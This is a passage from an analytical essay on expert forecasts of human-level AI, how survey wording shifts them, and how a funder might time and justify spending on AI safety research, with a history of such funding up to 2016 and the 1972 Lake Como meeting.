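Since occupations consist of tasks, the dates for occupations should be no later than the dates for tasks. Yet in the 2016 and 2022 surveys too, the 50% year for occupations was more than sixty years later than the 50% year for tasks. A funder who read only one of the two results could misjudge the experts' ten-year probability by a factor of three.

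Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. Before the question about all occupations, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then tried to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. This may have reminded them of obstacles that are easy to overlook when answering the broader question about tasks. It may equally have made them give too much weight to one job that is hard to automate. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

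Müller and Bostrom asked about "most human professions", an easier target than either of these, and didn't ask respondents to think about particular jobs first. If thinking about surgeons and salespeople makes forecasts more accurate, the dates their respondents gave were probably too early. Sutton's complaint that the questions discouraged careful thought would then have some basis.

The second experiment compared two ways of asking when HLMI will arrive. A fixed-probability question gives a probability, such as 10%, and asks for the year by which HLMI will be that likely. A fixed-year question gives a date, such as ten years from now, and asks how likely HLMI is by then. Both ask for points on the same curve of probability over time, so a person with settled beliefs would give consistent answers. In 2023, however, respondents given probabilities put an even chance of HLMI 17 years away,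 while those given dates put it 34 years away. The fixed-year version also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022.

All the early polls that asked for probabilities used the fixed-probability form, so this effect matters for the figures a funder had in 2013. If the fixed-year form had doubled the time from 2013 to each date in Müller and Bostrom's poll, the 10% year would move from 2022 to 2031 and the 50% year from 2040 to 2067. The implied chance of HLMI within ten years would fall from 12% to about 6%, and the chance within twenty years from 34% to about 12%. The same adjustment to the TOP100's answers, which also removes the AGI group's influence, gives about 5% and 9%. The adjustment is rough, since Grace's team measured the doubling at the 50% point of a different survey ten years later. Adamczewski reported that the median answer to that survey's fixed-year question was still a 10%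 chance within ten years.

Some critics suspect that people unused to small probabilities say 5% or 10% when they mean something far smaller. One piece of evidence is that college graduates who estimated the risk of human extinction from AI gave answers nearly a million times lower when they first saw examples of very unlikely events, such as death by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Grace replied that someone who believes in a one-in-a-million chance would normally write 0% or 1%. The problem is also less serious for Müller and Bostrom's poll, because the pollsters supplied the 10% and respondents chose only the year. Anyone who considered HLMI extremely unlikely for centuries could have named a year centuries away or ticked "never", and few did.

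Of the surveys' flaws, question wording gives the strongest reason to think the published figures overstated the near-term probability. It could have doubled the ten-year figure and nearly tripled the twenty-year one. But nobody knows which wording produces the most accurate estimates, so a funder could not treat the lower figures as corrections.

### Why poor forecasts don't support a late date

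Even if the polls were worthless, that would not have given a funder in 2013 a reason to act as if HLMI were far away. Armstrong and Sotala concluded from the poor record of predictions that people should greatly increase the uncertainty in any forecast of AI. A more uncertain forecast spreads its probability over more years, including some early ones.

The table shows how much this matters. The first row uses the log-normal curve from the previous section, and the other rows use a different spread or median.

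| Median | Spread *σ* | Within 10 years | Within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 years | 0.86 | 12% | 36% |
| 27 years | 1.2 | 20% | 40% |
| 60 years | 1.2 | 7% | 18% |

If a funder trusts the experts' median but thinks they were too sure of it, widening the spread around that median raises the chance that human-level AI arrives early. If the funder also thinks the experts were too optimistic and moves the median to 60 years away, the chance of arrival within twenty years is still 18%. With the original spread, the median would have to be about 148 years away for that chance to fall to 1%, and with a wider spread it would have to be even later.

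Being that confident requires evidence that HLMI is far off, and the unreliability of forecasters doesn't provide it. The sceptics were forecasting too, and when Brooks said that malevolent AI was not worth worrying about for a few hundred years, he had no more feedback on such predictions than the optimists did. In 2009 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggested that a few thousand years was a more reasonable estimate than several decades for machines smarter than people. Muehlhauser responded in the 2013 article for MIRI that nobody should be 70% confident that AI was less than 30 years away, or 70% confident that it was more than 100 years away. This still leaves room for considerable scepticism, since someone who sees a 30% chance within a century and spreads it evenly gives the first twenty years only a 6% chance.

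A better argument for a low near-term probability is based on what machines still can't do. In 2016 Muehlhauser confidently predicted that there would be no HLMI within ten years, partly because he saw too many unsolved problems between existing systems and human-level ability. His 70% interval ran from 10 to 120 years. This reasoning can justify a ten-year probability well below 12%. It is less helpful for twenty or thirty years, because researchers might solve several of the problems in that time. He also admitted that lower bounds like his 10 years came mostly from people's gut feelings.

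Uncertainty alone doesn't justify a 10% chance either. Nobody knows when people will build a time machine, but that is no reason to expect one by 2033. The polls do add a little evidence about HLMI. As Muehlhauser observed, experts could have agreed that it was at least a century away, but they didn't. Many people who knew the field's methods and its history of disappointment were still unwilling to rule out an early arrival.

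Grace defends using such answers by arguing that policy always depends on guesses about the future, whether or not anyone states them. A funder who ignored the polls and gave nothing to safety research in 2013 was still guessing that HLMI was too unlikely in the near term, or too hard to prepare for, to justify the cost.

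## Deciding from the whole distribution instead of the median

The experts Müller and Bostrom polled thought that superintelligence would probably come within a few decades and might well be bad for humanity. Müller and Bostrom argued that this "should be reason enough to do research" on its impact before it was too late. They also argued, more modestly and without relying on the poll, that somebody should investigate the risks because they knew of no compelling reason why progress in AI would stop or why superintelligent machines would be good for people.

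A funder can't work out from either argument how much research to pay for or when to start, because "before it is too late" could mean 2014 or 2035. To choose, a funder has to weigh the consequences of preparing too late against those of preparing too early, and the median alone isn't enough for that.

### The best date to be ready

People leave early for a flight because missing it is much worse than waiting an hour at the gate. A funder who wanted safety methods to be usable by 2050, the TOP100's median year for a 50% chance of HLMI, would have no such margin. If the forecast was right, there was an even chance that HLMI would arrive before the methods.

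How much earlier to aim depends on the two costs. Let *r* be the readiness date, the year by which the field has usable safety methods, and *T* the unknown year in which HLMI arrives. Suppose that each year the methods are late costs *a* and each year they are early costs *b*. The expected cost is then

*C*(*r*) = *a* × E[max(*r* − *T*, 0)] + *b* × E[max(*T* − *r*, 0)]

where E stands for the average over all possible arrival years. Now suppose the funder postpones the readiness date by a year. If HLMI has already arrived by *r*, which has probability *F*(*r*), the methods come a year later still, and this costs *a*. If it hasn't, the funder saves *b*. Postponing makes sense as long as *a* × *F*(*r*) is smaller than *b* × (1 − *F*(*r*)), so the best date is the one at which the two are equal:

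*F*(*r*) = *b* / (*a* + *b*)

The median is the right target only if a year late is exactly as bad as a year early (*a* = *b*). If a year late is nine times as bad, the right-hand side is one tenth, and the funder should aim for the year by which the chance of human-level AI reaches 10%. The table applies the rule to the poll, interpolating linearly between the median answers.

| A year late costs | Target probability | All respondents | TOP100 |
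|---|---|---|---|
| As much as a year early | 50% | 2040 | 2050 |
| 3 times as much | 25% | 2029 | 2034 |
| 9 times as much | 10% | 2022 | 2024 |
| 19 times as much | 5% | 2018 | 2019 |

Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, traces this result to work from the 1960s and warns that a single-number forecast can't be judged until someone specifies how errors are penalized. His simulation compares a statistician who knows how a volatile asset price behaves with a pessimist who predicts 0.05 every day. The pessimist does slightly better if the penalty is proportional to the size of the error, but much worse if it is proportional to the error's square.

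Electricity companies face a similar choice when they decide how much reserve power to hold in case the wind drops. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) treats this as buying protection against an uncertain loss. If a unit of protection costs a tenth of the loss it prevents, the buyer should get enough to cover 90% of the possible outcomes. A company that held only enough reserve for the median outcome would run short half the time.

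For AI safety, *a* is the expected harm from a year in which HLMI exists and nobody knows how to control it. *b* includes the other things the money could have done in the meantime and the risk that early researchers study the wrong kind of machine. Someone who takes the danger seriously will probably think *a* is much more than nine times *b*. Someone who agrees with Brooks that such machines will be harmless tools will set *a* near zero, so for them there is no hurry even if HLMI is coming next year. The rule gives people who doubt the danger no reason to act early, but it does show that people who accept the danger can't justify waiting by citing a median of 2050.

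The assumption that costs grow steadily with each year suits a problem that does gradual damage. But a catastrophe might do all its harm at once, causing a fixed loss *K* whether the methods were one year late or twenty. Postponing the readiness date by a year then raises the expected loss by *K* times the chance that HLMI arrives in that year. Postponing is therefore worthwhile only while the yearly chance of arrival, given that HLMI hasn't arrived yet, is below *b*/*K*. The TOP100's medians imply a yearly chance of about 1% up to 2024 and 1.7% just after. On these figures, anyone who thinks a catastrophe is more than about 110 times as bad as being a year early should want the methods ready immediately.

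### Research that takes twenty years

Safety research had barely begun, and Muehlhauser expected it to take several decades. If the field started in 2013 and needed 20 years, its methods would be ready in 2033. The TOP100's answers imply about a 24% chance that HLMI would arrive before then. To have the methods ready by the group's 10% year, 2024, the field would have had to start in 2004.

The next table gives the chance of being late for other lead times, again from the TOP100's medians. The last column shows how bad being a year late must be, compared with being a year early, before a funder in 2013 should start at once.

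| Years of research needed | Late if it starts in 2013 | Late if it starts in 2023 | Start at once if a year late costs at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 16% | 21 times as much |
| 10 | 9% | 24% | 10 times as much |
| 20 | 24% | 39% | 3.2 times as much |
| 30 | 39% | 56% | 1.6 times as much |

If the safety research would take 20 years, the argument for starting in 2013 doesn't require an extreme view of the danger. Finishing a year late only has to be a little over three times as bad as finishing a year early. If the research would take five years, a funder could reasonably wait unless the ratio was above twenty. The length of the research therefore matters about as much as the date of HLMI, but the pollsters didn't ask about it.

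The simple rule leaves out discounting, the interest on unspent money and the value of waiting for better information. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) uses a more detailed model that includes interest, discounting and a possible late warning. It tentatively concludes that funders, who were then spending at most 3% of their capital on AI risk each year, should spend at least 5%.

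### Why early scenarios deserve extra weight

Early work on AI risk doesn't have to be technical research. The philosopher Toby Ord, who advised Müller and Bostrom on their questions, thought most technical research should wait. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), he argued that people are "nearsighted" about distant threats. Someone who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer may later learn that another risk was more urgent, that a different part of the AI problem mattered more, that regulation would have been more useful, or that mainstream researchers would have done the same work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value it would have later.

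Some other kinds of work gain from an early start. An hour spent recruiting people, some of whom will recruit others, might bring in a hundred hours of work later. Changing a movement's direction does more good before it has gone far the wrong way, and skills are more useful to someone who has decades left to use them. Ord therefore recommended spending about ten years building up the field before doing most of the direct research. He allowed for some early research, which could show whether the risk was credible and help the subject gain academic respect. He also saw some reason to start early if the research had to be done in many successive stages, but he was least certain about this.

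Ord based his timing on the 50% years from the Müller–Bostrom poll, which were 2040 for all respondents and 2050 for the TOP100. He inferred that most of the risk was something like 25 to 35 years away. But the same forecasts give a 50% chance that HLMI arrives before those years. A field that spent the 2010s recruiting and left most of its research until the 2030s would be well prepared if HLMI came in 2060 but would have very little to offer if it came in 2030.

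*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) argues that an additional year of work makes more difference if the risk arrives early. Many people will have the chance to work on a risk that arrives in 2070, but only those already alive and working can do anything about one that arrives in 2030. The earlier risk will therefore get less work in total, and work on a risk has diminishing returns.

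In his model, nobody knows how hard the problem is, even to within a factor of ten or a hundred. He suggests that the chance of solving it then grows roughly with the logarithm of the total work, so equal percentage increases in work raise the chance equally. Suppose researchers will put in 100 years of work if HLMI comes soon and 1,000 if it comes later. One more year adds 1% to the smaller total and 0.1% to the larger one, so it raises the chance of success about ten times as much if HLMI comes soon.

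Cotton-Barratt compared work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years (*S*, for soon) with work aimed at the 50 years after that (*L*, for later). The ratio of their values is

*v*(*S*)/*v*(*L*) = *p*(*S*)/*p*(*L*) × *n*(*S*)/*n*(*L*) × *w*(*L*)/*w*(*S*)

where *p* is the probability of each scenario, *n* measures how well people can currently aim their work at it, and *w* is the total work it will receive. He asked researchers at his institute for estimates and used the medians. They thought early arrival 0.22 times as likely as later arrival, early work 1.5 times as well aimed, and the total for the later scenario ten times as large. Multiplied together, these make work on early arrival about three times as valuable.

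Cotton-Barratt then tried the opposite assumption, that all work attracts more work and the field grows exponentially until someone needs a solution. The value of more work on each scenario then depends on how much people have already done on it. The researchers' median estimate was that the later scenario had received three times as much work as the early one. Multiplying this by the probability ratio of 0.22 gives 0.66, so work on later arrival becomes about one and a half times as valuable as work on early arrival. He expected the truth to lie between the two results.

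These numbers are very rough, because there were only five to eight estimates of each quantity, all from colleagues at one institute that already worried about AI. In the direct comparison, taking the lowest estimate of every factor makes work on early scenarios about an eighth as valuable as later work, and taking the highest makes it about 150 times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt acknowledged that replacing one person's estimates with another's could reverse the conclusion, and that much depended on the logarithm.

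Still, the model shows that a low probability of early arrival isn't enough reason to ignore that scenario. With the median values for the other two factors, direct work on the early scenario is the better choice unless later arrival is more than 15 times as likely. Based on the TOP100's answers, later arrival is only about three times as likely.

Cotton-Barratt also had a psychological reason to expect that too little of this work would be done. If someone correctly gives AI a 1% chance of coming soon, it very probably won't, and in hindsight the chance will look much smaller than 1%. It is hard to ask people to spend twenty years on something that will very probably look like a waste of time. A movement that seemed to promise early AI could also lose credibility when AI didn't arrive, and then struggle to get attention for the more likely case that it comes later. He thought people could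 guard against this, and suggested separate efforts for early and later AI.

### An illustrative cost per life

The readiness rule helps decide when to start but not whether AI safety is a better use of money than anything else. For this, a funder could have tried an expected-value calculation. The following one is purely illustrative. It starts from the 7% chance of HLMI by 2033 that results if every silent TOP100 author is counted as giving no chance at all. It adds the 8% chance of existential catastrophe that the TOP100 respondents gave on average, and assumes that such a catastrophe would kill all of the roughly 7.1 billion people alive in 2013:

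7% × 8% × 7.1 billion ≈ 40 million expected deaths

If $100 million of research reduced this risk by one thousandth, it would save about 40,000 lives in expectation, at roughly $2,500 each. If it reduced the risk by only one millionth, it would save about 40 lives, at $2.5 million each.

Donors in 2013 could compare these figures with the cost of insecticide-treated bednets, one of the cheapest known ways to save lives. The charity evaluator GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation (AMF)* (2012, updated November 2013) gives a cost of about $3,400 per child's life saved, and its *Mass Distribution of Long-Lasting Insecticide-Treated Nets (LLINs)* (2012) gives just under $2,300. Research would be about as cost-effective as bednets if it removed a thousandth of the risk, but over 700 times worse if it removed a millionth.

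Governments use a much more generous standard. Trottenberg and Rivkin (2013), in *Guidance on Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life*, told analysts at the US Department of Transportation to count $9.1 million for each death a measure is expected to prevent, and to test values from $5.2 million to $12.9 million. The figure comes from studies of how much more American workers earn for riskier jobs. If 10,000 people will each give up $1,000 a year to lower their annual risk of death by one in 10,000, together they pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. By this standard, even the research that removes only a millionth of the risk is worth its price.

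But a US agency would normally count American lives, and there were about 316 million Americans in 2013. If it counted only them, the research would cost about $57,000 per life if it removed one thousandth of the risk, but $57 million if it removed one millionth, which fails the $9.1 million standard. To meet that standard, the research would have to remove about one part in 160,000 of the risk. To match bednets at $3,400 per life, counting everyone in the world, it would have to remove about one part in 1,350.

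The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their starting values, including the reduction of one thousandth.

| Input | Starting value | Less favourable | Cost per life | More favourable | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI by 2033 | 7% | 1.5% | $11,700 | 24% | $730 |
| Catastrophe if HLMI exists | 8% | 1% | $20,000 | 18% | $1,100 |
| People counted | 7.1 billion | 316 million | $57,000 | 8 billion | $2,200 |
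| Money spent | $100 million | $1 billion | $25,000 | $10 million | $250 |
| Share of the risk removed | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | $2.5 million | 1 in 100 | $250 |

The cost of saving a life depends more on the share of the risk that research can remove than on the forecast of HLMI. Replacing the 7% with 1.5%, the lowest of the estimates for the TOP100, multiplies that cost by less than five, whereas the share of the risk changes it by a factor of thousands. The polls contain no information about that share, which depends on whether early work could help at all. A funder would have to judge that from the research itself.

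### Weak links in the example

Respondents gave the 8% for HLMI arriving at any date, so it isn't an estimate of the risk from early arrival. Someone who expected HLMI in 2060 would have pictured a world with nearly fifty years to prepare. Early HLMI would leave less time, so its risk could well be higher than 8%, but nobody asked respondents about that case. The people who expected HLMI soonest may also have been more or less worried than the others, and multiplying two group averages hides any such link.

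Respondents also expected a delay between HLMI and superintelligence. The TOP100's median probability that machines would greatly surpass people was only 5% within two years of HLMI and 50% within thirty. If HLMI arrived in 2033, a catastrophe might not follow until the 2050s, and researchers could study real machines in the meantime. In an extreme case, early research would matter only if superintelligence followed within two years. If a catastrophe were also equally likely whatever the speed of the transition, the cost per life would be 20 times as high, or about $50,000 even at a reduction of one thousandth.

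The assumption that everyone dies is also questionable. "Existential catastrophe" usually includes outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future, so some of the 8% may cover cases with many survivors.

The example undervalues the research in two ways. It counts only arrivals of HLMI before 2033, but methods that are ready by then would probably still be of some use if HLMI came in 2045. It also gives no value to the future generations who would never be born. Including them would make the number of lives at stake so large that many people would stop trusting the calculation.

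### Tiny probabilities

Critics compare the argument for AI safety to a "Pascal's mugging". In this thought experiment, which Eliezer Yudkowsky described in 2007 and Bostrom retold in 2009, a stranger demands a small sum and promises an enormous reward in return. However unlikely the stranger is to keep the promise, they can name a reward large enough to make paying look worthwhile. Most people think that reasoning which leads them to hand over the money is flawed.

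A common reply is that the risk from AI isn't tiny. In the example it is 7% × 8%, or about one in 180. Spread over twenty years, each person's annual risk of death is about one in 3,600. That is nearly three times the one-in-10,000 risk of dying in a car crash, which Trottenberg and Rivkin mention as typical of the risks regulators deal with.

This reply doesn't fully answer the objection. *Is voting a Pascal's mugging?*, a 2026 post on an online forum about effective charity, points out that what matters is the probability that one's own effort makes the difference, not the size of the danger. That probability is about one in 180,000 if the $100 million removes a thousandth of the risk, and about one in 180 million if it removes a millionth.

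The larger of these probabilities is within the range that people often act on. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* notes that societies routinely prevent or insure against risks of one in a million, and contrasts this with appeals to probabilities like 10^−20. But a regulator who makes millions of cars slightly safer can expect to save a fairly predictable number of lives, while a funder of AI safety would almost certainly prevent no catastrophe but would have a very small chance of saving everyone. People who dislike that kind of bet may reasonably want a lower expected cost per life saved.

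Dividing the effort among many donors makes each person's chance of making the difference smaller. Someone who gives $1,000 towards the $100 million has about a one in 18 billion chance, even if the whole project cuts the risk by one thousandth. But each person's cost falls in the same proportion. *Pascal's mugging*, an encyclopedia-style article, compares the case for AI safety with the case for voting in an election, where one vote also hardly ever decides the result. It would be odd if the same project were reasonable for one rich donor but a Pascal's mugging for 100,000 ordinary donors, so it seems better to judge the project as a whole.

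The objection therefore fails if research could remove about a thousandth of the risk, because AI safety then looks competitive with bednets even without counting future people. The objection is much stronger if research could remove only a millionth. A donor could then prefer AI safety to bednets only by adding about five trillion future lives, which is uncomfortably close to accepting the stranger's offer because he named a larger reward.

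### Numbers too soft to multiply

Each input in the example is uncertain, and multiplying them compounds the errors. If three inputs are each too high by a factor of three, their product is 27 times too high. The $2,500 figure also looks much more comparable to GiveWell's $3,400 than it should. No evidence supports the one thousandth in the AI example, whereas GiveWell had strong evidence that bednets reduce child deaths, and data on what they cost and how many people used them. Even so, GiveWell warned readers not to take its cost estimates literally.

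This creates a problem for anyone who chooses between causes by estimated cost per life. An estimate based on weak data can be far too low, an error that is much less likely with good data. A donor who always picks the lowest estimate will tend to pick the most overoptimistic one. A sensible donor should therefore adjust a speculative cost estimate upward, and could reasonably prefer bednets at $3,400 per life to AI safety at a nominal $2,500.

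But giving nothing to safety research is also a guess, as Grace argued about the polls. If the money would otherwise buy bednets, giving nothing is right only if research removes less than about one part in 1,350 of the risk, or if one of the other inputs is much less favorable than assumed. People can at least argue about that claim. The calculation is more useful for finding such thresholds than for estimating the cost per life saved.

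This objection applies less to the readiness rule because the rule uses fewer numbers. For a 20-year programme, a funder needs only the chance of arrival by 2033 and a view on whether being a year late is more than about three times as bad as being a year early. If that chance is 7% instead of 24%, the threshold rises from about three to about 13. A funder worried about human extinction can be very unsure of the exact ratio and still be confident that it is higher than 13.

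### Better uses for the money

A donor could accept everything so far and still think other causes deserved the money more, because malaria was certain to kill children in 2014 and HLMI might never arrive. For small donations in 2012, this was a strong argument, since bednets had much better evidence and AI safety had no clear cost advantage.

At the end of 2013 the comparison was less simple, because the Against Malaria Foundation couldn't spend the money it already had. GiveWell had tracked over $10.6 million in donations resulting from its recommendation, but the charity had struggled to agree large distributions with governments and had spent only a small part of the money from the previous two years. GiveWell stopped recommending it that November. A donor with $100 million could not simply have saved 30,000 lives there at $3,400 each. Other charities could have used some of the money,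 but the cost of saving the next life usually rises as a donor gives more.

Prioritising AI over other threats to humanity is harder to justify. Cotton-Barratt argued that, all else being equal, people should prefer to work on risks that might come early. This argument also favours work on nuclear war and engineered pandemics, perhaps more than work on AI, because either could have happened in 2014, when hardly anyone thought HLMI could. The reason to choose AI was that far fewer people were working on it, so each additional researcher would increase the total by a larger percentage.

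A funder could have given a few million dollars to a small number of researchers instead of choosing between $100 million and nothing. This would have been a cheap way to start finding out how much of the risk research could remove, which was the most important unknown. If the researchers made no progress, the funder would have lost about as much as it cost to save a thousand children with bednets, which is a serious loss but not a reckless bet. If they found problems people could work on, others could decide on larger grants with better evidence than any poll could give.

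## What funders did up to 2016 and what early research produced

In 2013, when Müller and Bostrom finished their poll, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford did nearly all the research on how people might lose control of advanced AI. Together they spent roughly $1.5 million that year. By 2016 the field was spending over four times as much, and a large American funder, the Open Philanthropy Project, had made it a priority. Some AI researchers still thought it was too early to do useful work on the problem, as their predecessors had said in 1972.

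### Spending from 2000 to 2016

Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, its official purpose until 2007 was to create a friendly, self-improving AI, so not all of its early spending was on what is now called safety research. In 2001 it began developing Flare, a programming language for AI, which it cancelled in 2003.

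The sums were small at first. *SIAI* (2011), a prospective donor's review of the institute's tax returns, shows that the institute had about $32,000 left at the end of 2004. In 2007 three donors, including the investor Peter Thiel, gave it $323,000. In 2009 it lost about $119,000 to theft. Its staff told GiveWell (2011) that it spent about $500,000 a year and had raised $500,000–700,000 in the past year, including $250,000 from Thiel. If it spent $100,000 a year up to 2005 and $500,000 a year from 2006 to 2009, its first decade cost $2.6 million, though the true figure is probably lower.

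The records are better from 2010. The first two columns of figures below come from the tax returns in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*. The last column comes from AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), which estimates spending by every organization explicitly working on the risks of superintelligence.

| Year | MIRI's income | MIRI's spending | Whole field's spending |
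|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $0.91 million | $0.64 million | |
| 2011 | $0.95 million | $0.96 million | |
| 2012 | $1.63 million | $1.31 million | |
| 2013 | $1.72 million | $0.70 million | |
| 2014 | $1.13 million | $0.95 million | $1.75 million |
| 2015 | $1.66 million | $1.65 million | $3.28 million |
| 2016 | $2.36 million | $1.76 million | $6.56 million |

MIRI's spending almost halved in 2013, but its research did not necessarily shrink. Its earlier budgets also covered the Singularity Summit, an annual public conference about future technology that it ran until 2012, so they overstate what it spent on research. MIRI then sold the conference and concentrated on mathematical research. It took its present name in February 2013, according to its *Transparency and Financials*.

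In 2014 the field consisted almost entirely of MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, which spent about $0.8 million. By 2016 these two accounted for less than half of total spending. Google DeepMind, Google Brain and OpenAI spent about $1.6 million on safety researchers, and most of the remaining $2 million came from grants by the Future of Life Institute, a young non-profit in Boston. Elon Musk had given the institute $10 million in January 2015. That July it chose 37 of nearly 300 applicants to share about $7 million, of which Open Philanthropy contributed $1.2 million.

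Counting grants like these in the year they were awarded would overstate early spending, because universities spend grant money slowly. AI Impacts therefore assumed that the recipients spent nothing in 2015, 37% of their money in 2016 and the rest later. The same delay affected Open Philanthropy's 2016 grants. It gave MIRI $500,000 and promised about $5.6 million over five years to the new Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Stuart Russell was setting up at Berkeley. The centre spent only about $50,000 of its grant in its first few months.

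Some of the figures are little better than guesses. The estimate for companies takes the amount of time researchers spent on safety, based on informal conversations, and multiplies it by an assumed cost of $300,000 per researcher. The 2015 total includes $150,000 for OpenAI, which was announced only that December. The amount the Future of Humanity Institute spent on AI before 2014 is uncertain, because it also studied other risks and, as part of a university, filed no tax return of its own. If the institute spent between nothing and $0.8 million a year on AI from its founding in 2005 until 2014, the whole field spent between $18 million and $25 million from 2000 to 2016.

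That range leaves out unpaid work and all research by people who didn't consider themselves part of the field. For instance, computer scientists had long studied how to verify that programs behave correctly. Some of that research may have been more useful than the work the estimate includes, but nobody has worked out how much of it to count.

### Open Philanthropy's change of mind

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, advised donors not to support the Singularity Institute. He said little in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* about when human-level AI would arrive. He thought the institute's plan to give a powerful AI a carefully designed goal was dangerous, because a small mistake in the goal could be disastrous. He suggested that it would be safer to build AI as a tool that recommends actions and leaves people to carry them out. He also saw few signs that the institute's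 staff were suited to the task. He rejected some supporters' argument that the stakes justified a donation even if the institute had only a minute chance of being right. However, he considered reducing existential risks a promising area for donors.

Four years later Karnofsky was running Open Philanthropy, which had grown out of GiveWell, and planned to make the risks of advanced AI one of its main priorities. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) gave the forecast behind this decision. The forecast was about transformative AI, which he defined as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. A system that greatly accelerated scientific research could qualify even if it lacked many human abilities and was no use for most jobs.

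He put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He was fairly confident that the most thorough investigation possible would support that estimate, and highly confident that it would support a figure of at least 1%. Without this view, AI would probably still have been one of Open Philanthropy's causes, but he would not have ranked it so highly. He had also looked for other changes of similar size that might come within 20 years and, apart from pandemics, found few that seemed much more likely than transformative AI.

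A funder has much more reason to hurry if the chance of early human-level AI is 10% than if it is 1%. Under the readiness rule from the previous section, a funder who expects research to take 20 years should start at once at 10% if being a year late is at least nine times as bad as being a year early. At 1%, being a year late has to be at least 99 times as bad. Someone worried about human extinction could accept either ratio, but someone who expected a damaging accident might accept only the lower one.

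Karnofsky considered the TOP100 poll the most useful of the expert surveys, following the review that Muehlhauser had written for Open Philanthropy after leaving MIRI. He noted that both the median and the mean 10% year fell within 20 years of 2016. This used only part of the poll's data. Linear interpolation between the group's medians gives a chance of about 27% for the same 20 years, given that nobody had built HLMI by 2016. If everyone who didn't answer is counted as seeing no chance, this falls to about 8%, below his first threshold but well above his second. Transformative AI usually requires less than HLMI, so in most cases it should also come no later.

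He still put little weight on the poll, mainly because he thought most respondents had answered without much preparation. He had learned from GiveWell's experience with cost estimates that people often discover important considerations only when they break a question into parts. He also worried that enthusiasts were more likely to take part, which would make the predicted dates too early.

Two of Karnofsky's other worries were reasons the forecast dates could be too late. Respondents might have projected past progress forward without allowing for the growth in investment. Google had bought DeepMind for $500 million, and OpenAI's funders had pledged $1 billion, about 150 times what the whole safety field spent in 2016. Russell estimated that industry had probably invested more in five years than governments had since the field began. Averaging all the answers could also hide the views of the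 few people working on the methods that would turn out to matter. Karnofsky thought the errors in both directions were serious, and said that the surveys and trends alone would not have justified his view.

He relied more on long discussions with three young researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. They wanted to know whether human abilities depend on many specialized methods or a few general ones. Recent progress suggested that a few might be enough. On a standard test of image recognition, the best system's error rate had fallen from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, compared with 5.1% for a trained person. Deep learning, which trains networks with many layers of artificial neurons, produced most of the improvement, and researchers had also used it for speech, video games and the board game Go.

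The three then worked with three other researchers to list the main kinds of reasoning that machines still couldn't do. The list wasn't obviously long, several of the problems might have a common solution, and none clearly required decades of trial and error. The group's combined estimates gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance within 20 years.

Karnofsky's method had some of the weaknesses he had found in the surveys. His three main advisers were close friends he had met through GiveWell and the effective altruism movement, so they were at least as likely as poll respondents to share an interest in early dates. Readers couldn't check their reasoning either, because the list was unpublished and the conversations were private. Karnofsky acknowledged this and didn't expect the post to persuade many people. But the advisers had spent months on a question that most respondents had probably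 considered for a few minutes. He could also say what would have lowered his estimate, namely a longer and more varied list of problems or a much later 10% year in the surveys.

He also explained how this fitted with his earlier objection to tiny probabilities. He still thought that being unable to rule something out was no reason to give it a substantial chance, but after a year of investigation he felt able to tell this case from others that sounded equally plausible. For example, he gave at most a 5% chance that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat within 20 years.

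In 2013 the poll's results were nearly complete, but most of the progress in deep learning that impressed the advisers came later. The breakthrough in image recognition was only a year old, and no program had beaten a professional Go player without a handicap. A careful funder in 2013 would therefore have had a weaker technical case than Karnofsky had, and more reason to pay for an investigation before making large grants.

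### "Too early" in 1972 and in 2015

In June 1972, ten men met at the Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como to discuss the social implications of machine intelligence. Donald Michie organized the meeting and the Rockefeller Foundation paid for it. All were AI researchers except Lord Balfour of Burleigh, a banker whom Michie had invited as a lay assessor. *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents* (Powell, 2023) reconstructs their discussions from archives.

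The group worried that people would hand decisions to machines and lose control of systems they couldn't understand, and that "political megalomaniacs" would gain new tools of surveillance and persuasion. They also feared "international cut-throat competition" in machine intelligence. Some suggested remedies, including state monitoring of access to large databases and research on programs that could understand other programs. But John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, said it was "too early to speculate", and the group jointly concluded that the field needed more time to develop and recommended no action.

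Michie handed out the questionnaire on the first and last days and later sent it to the 67 computer scientists whose answers he published in 1973, so he seems to have run that poll himself.

Powell considers the claim that it was too early disingenuous, since the participants speculated freely in other respects. McCarthy, for example, made the bold forecast that future AI would help people choose better policies. Michie was trying to protect his laboratory. He knew that a government review by the mathematician James Lighthill was about to recommend moving British funding away from work like his. As the review approached, he added benefits to the meeting's agenda, which had been about threats.

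However, the group could still have been right even if its motives were suspect. AI programs in 1972 mostly followed rules that people had written by hand, an approach researchers later largely abandoned in favour of neural networks. Tools for understanding those programs would probably have been of little use for controlling the systems built fifty years later, so postponing technical research may have done very little harm.

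The group's main failure was that it didn't say how anyone could tell when to start. Michie tried to maintain interest in the subject. He asked for £4,000 for a two-year study, planned a second conference for 1974, then 1975, then 1976, and proposed an undergraduate course at Edinburgh. He couldn't find enough money or participants for the conference, and Balfour warned him that the others had shown little interest in the study. These projects were cheap, and a few people who followed the subject for decades could have noticed when useful research became possible.

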